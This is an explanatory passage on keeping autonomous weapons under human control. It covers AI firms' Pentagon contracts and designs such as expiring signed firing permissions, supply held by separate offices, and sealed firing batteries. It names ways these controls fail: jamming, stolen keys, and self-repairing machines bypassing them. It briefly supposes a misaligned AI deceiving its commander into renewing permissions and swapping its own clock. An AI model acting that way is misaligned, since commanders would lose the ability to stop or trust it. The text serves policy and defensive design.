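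OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Under the extracts the company published, its systems may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The restriction therefore depends partly on policy that the Pentagon itself writes, though OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the standards in force when it was signed. OpenAI also agreed to provide its models only through the cloud and not on the weapons themselves. This physical limit keeps the model dependent on a data centre and a radio link, but it would not prevent a model in the data centre from choosing targets and sending those targets to simpler drones.

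Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. The government had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war. Anthropic answered that it could not do this once the model was running on military systems. If that is right, a supplier can refuse to sell or update a model but cannot withdraw it from a military that already has it.

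### Permission that runs out

Engineers could build dependence into the weapon itself. One way is to give it a permission to fire that expires, like a parking ticket. It would work as follows:

1. The commander sends a digitally signed message that names the area, the kinds of target and an end time.
2. Before each shot, the weapon checks the signature and its own clock.
3. A new signed message moves the end time back.
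4. If no message arrives, the weapon can no longer fire.

A weapon whose permission to fight expires unless renewed will stop if it loses contact, whereas one that depends on a recall message will keep fighting if the message doesn't get through. Expiring permission works like the Hague Convention's one-hour limit for unanchored mines, except that the clock restarts at every contact.

The military objection is that an enemy can use the clock. In an invented example, a weapon tries to contact its base every hour, and jamming leaves it a 30 percent chance of succeeding each time. If each attempt is independent of the others and the permission lasts *n* hours, the chance that a whole period passes without a renewal is

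$$0.7^{\,n}$$

| Permission lasts | Chance that no renewal arrives in time | Longest time it can fire after control is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 12% | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 1.4% | 12 hours |
| 24 hours | 0.02% | 24 hours |

A longer permission makes jamming much less useful, but it also lengthens the time during which nobody can stop the weapon. The figures are too favorable to the defender, because real jamming can last all day and make every attempt fail at once. An enemy who learned when the permission ends could also shelter until then. Anyone who stole the signing keys could keep renewing the permission.

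A misaligned AI system whose goal was to keep fighting would have a reason to mislead its commander into granting renewals. If it could also repair its own machines, it could replace the clock.

Armies sometimes want their weapons to expire anyway. American scatterable mines can destroy themselves after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days, depending on the type and setting, so that friendly troops can cross the same ground later. A weapon that disables itself is also less useful to an enemy who captures it. So the objection is partly about who sets the timer, since commanders more readily accept one that suits their plan than one imposed by a treaty.

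### When contact is lost

A stricter design would disarm the weapon as soon as it lost its link, but an enemy could then disarm a whole fleet by jamming its links. A disarmed machine can still move if its design allows. A ground robot that locks its gun and drives home is out of action for a few hours, whereas one that shuts down completely in no man's land may be captured.

Even this would be too restrictive for some weapons. If a ship's defensive gun locked whenever jamming began, the crew would be unable to use it just when missiles arrived. An exception for shots at incoming missiles would solve most of that problem and add little risk, because such a gun protects a small area and endangers little else. A general exception for self-protection would be far riskier, because a robot that is always allowed to shoot to protect itself could also shoot the mechanics who come to disable it.

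Undersea weapons are the hardest case because they may be out of contact for weeks by design. They could not work with a lock that required constant contact, and renewals would rarely reach them. A fixed operating life, as in the land-mine rules, would suit them better. A navy could set it to the planned length of the patrol, plus a small margin for the journey home.

### Separate hands on fuel, ammunition and repair

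At the force level, a government can put supplies under the control of people who do not command the weapons. One office could release fuel, a second ammunition and a third spare parts. Each would have its own staff and chain of command, and would release only a week's supply at a time. The force would need all three supplies to keep operating, so any one office could stop it. A general planning a coup would have to win over three offices instead of one, and an AI system that had taken over the command network would still lack access to the depots.

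The size of the stocks matters as much as who controls access to them. A force with three days of fuel at its forward base can fight for about three days after deliveries stop, whether or not its software obeys its operators. A government can therefore set how long its machines can operate without resupply by deciding how much to store near them.

Soldiers would object, with good reason, that low stocks lose wars. An enemy who bombs one road could stop the whole force, and more frequent deliveries put more drivers in danger. Relying on three offices also makes delays more likely. If each delivers on time in 99 percent of weeks, independently of the others, all three do so in about 97 percent (0.99³), and the force goes short in one or two weeks a year. An enemy could also stop the force by bribing or hacking only the weakest office.

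Having separate offices control supplies offers little protection if the machines can take what they need. Armed robots that guard a fuel depot already control it in practice, regardless of who is authorized to release the fuel. Separate control therefore requires either armed people at the depots or depots too far away for the machines to reach.

How much these measures hinder a military depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A small attack drone hardly needs any of them, because its battery lasts only minutes. They matter for machines that can stay out for weeks, such as armed boats, but a boat on a long patrol can often wait a few hours for a renewal. The measures most hinder a country fighting for its survival under heavy jamming, and such a country is unlikely to accept limits that its enemy ignores.

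### Energy and repair

The existing rules deal with energy and repair only incidentally. Neither the December draft nor In den Bosch's summary of the final text covers how a weapon gets its power or who maintains it. Directive 3000.09 does not limit refuelling or repair by machines. Amended Protocol II comes closest, because it relies on a mine's battery running out, but it applies to mines and similar devices, not to robots that drive or fly.

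Some of the general rules would apply indirectly to a self-sustaining weapon. The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it is hard to see how anyone could anticipate the effects of a weapon that ran for years. Under the draft, states should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and attacks its targets. A machine might therefore need a new legal review if it replaced its own camera with a different model, but not if it changed its own wheels.

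Diplomats have understandably not covered weapons that supply themselves, since their subject is unlawful attacks and no army has such a weapon. A broad ban on self-supply would be a mistake, because solar panels at outposts save convoy drivers' lives by reducing fuel deliveries.

A narrower rule could copy the mine's battery. The vehicle could charge itself from the sun, but its firing circuit would run on a separate, sealed battery that nothing on board could recharge. A circuit that draws 0.05 watts uses 36 watt-hours in thirty days, so the battery could be about the size of a few phone batteries. After a month the vehicle could still drive and watch, but it could not shoot until a person fitted a new battery. An enemy could not jam this safeguard, and inspectors could check a sealed battery more easily than software. However, an enemy could wait out the month, and the owner would have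 to reach every vehicle before its battery ran out.

The design would also have to stop the robot from powering its gun another way, such as by running a wire from its main battery, which is hard to guarantee on a machine that can repair itself. An automated depot could also swap the sealed batteries unless people held the stock. If the force's machines could make the batteries, it would no longer need people to supply them.
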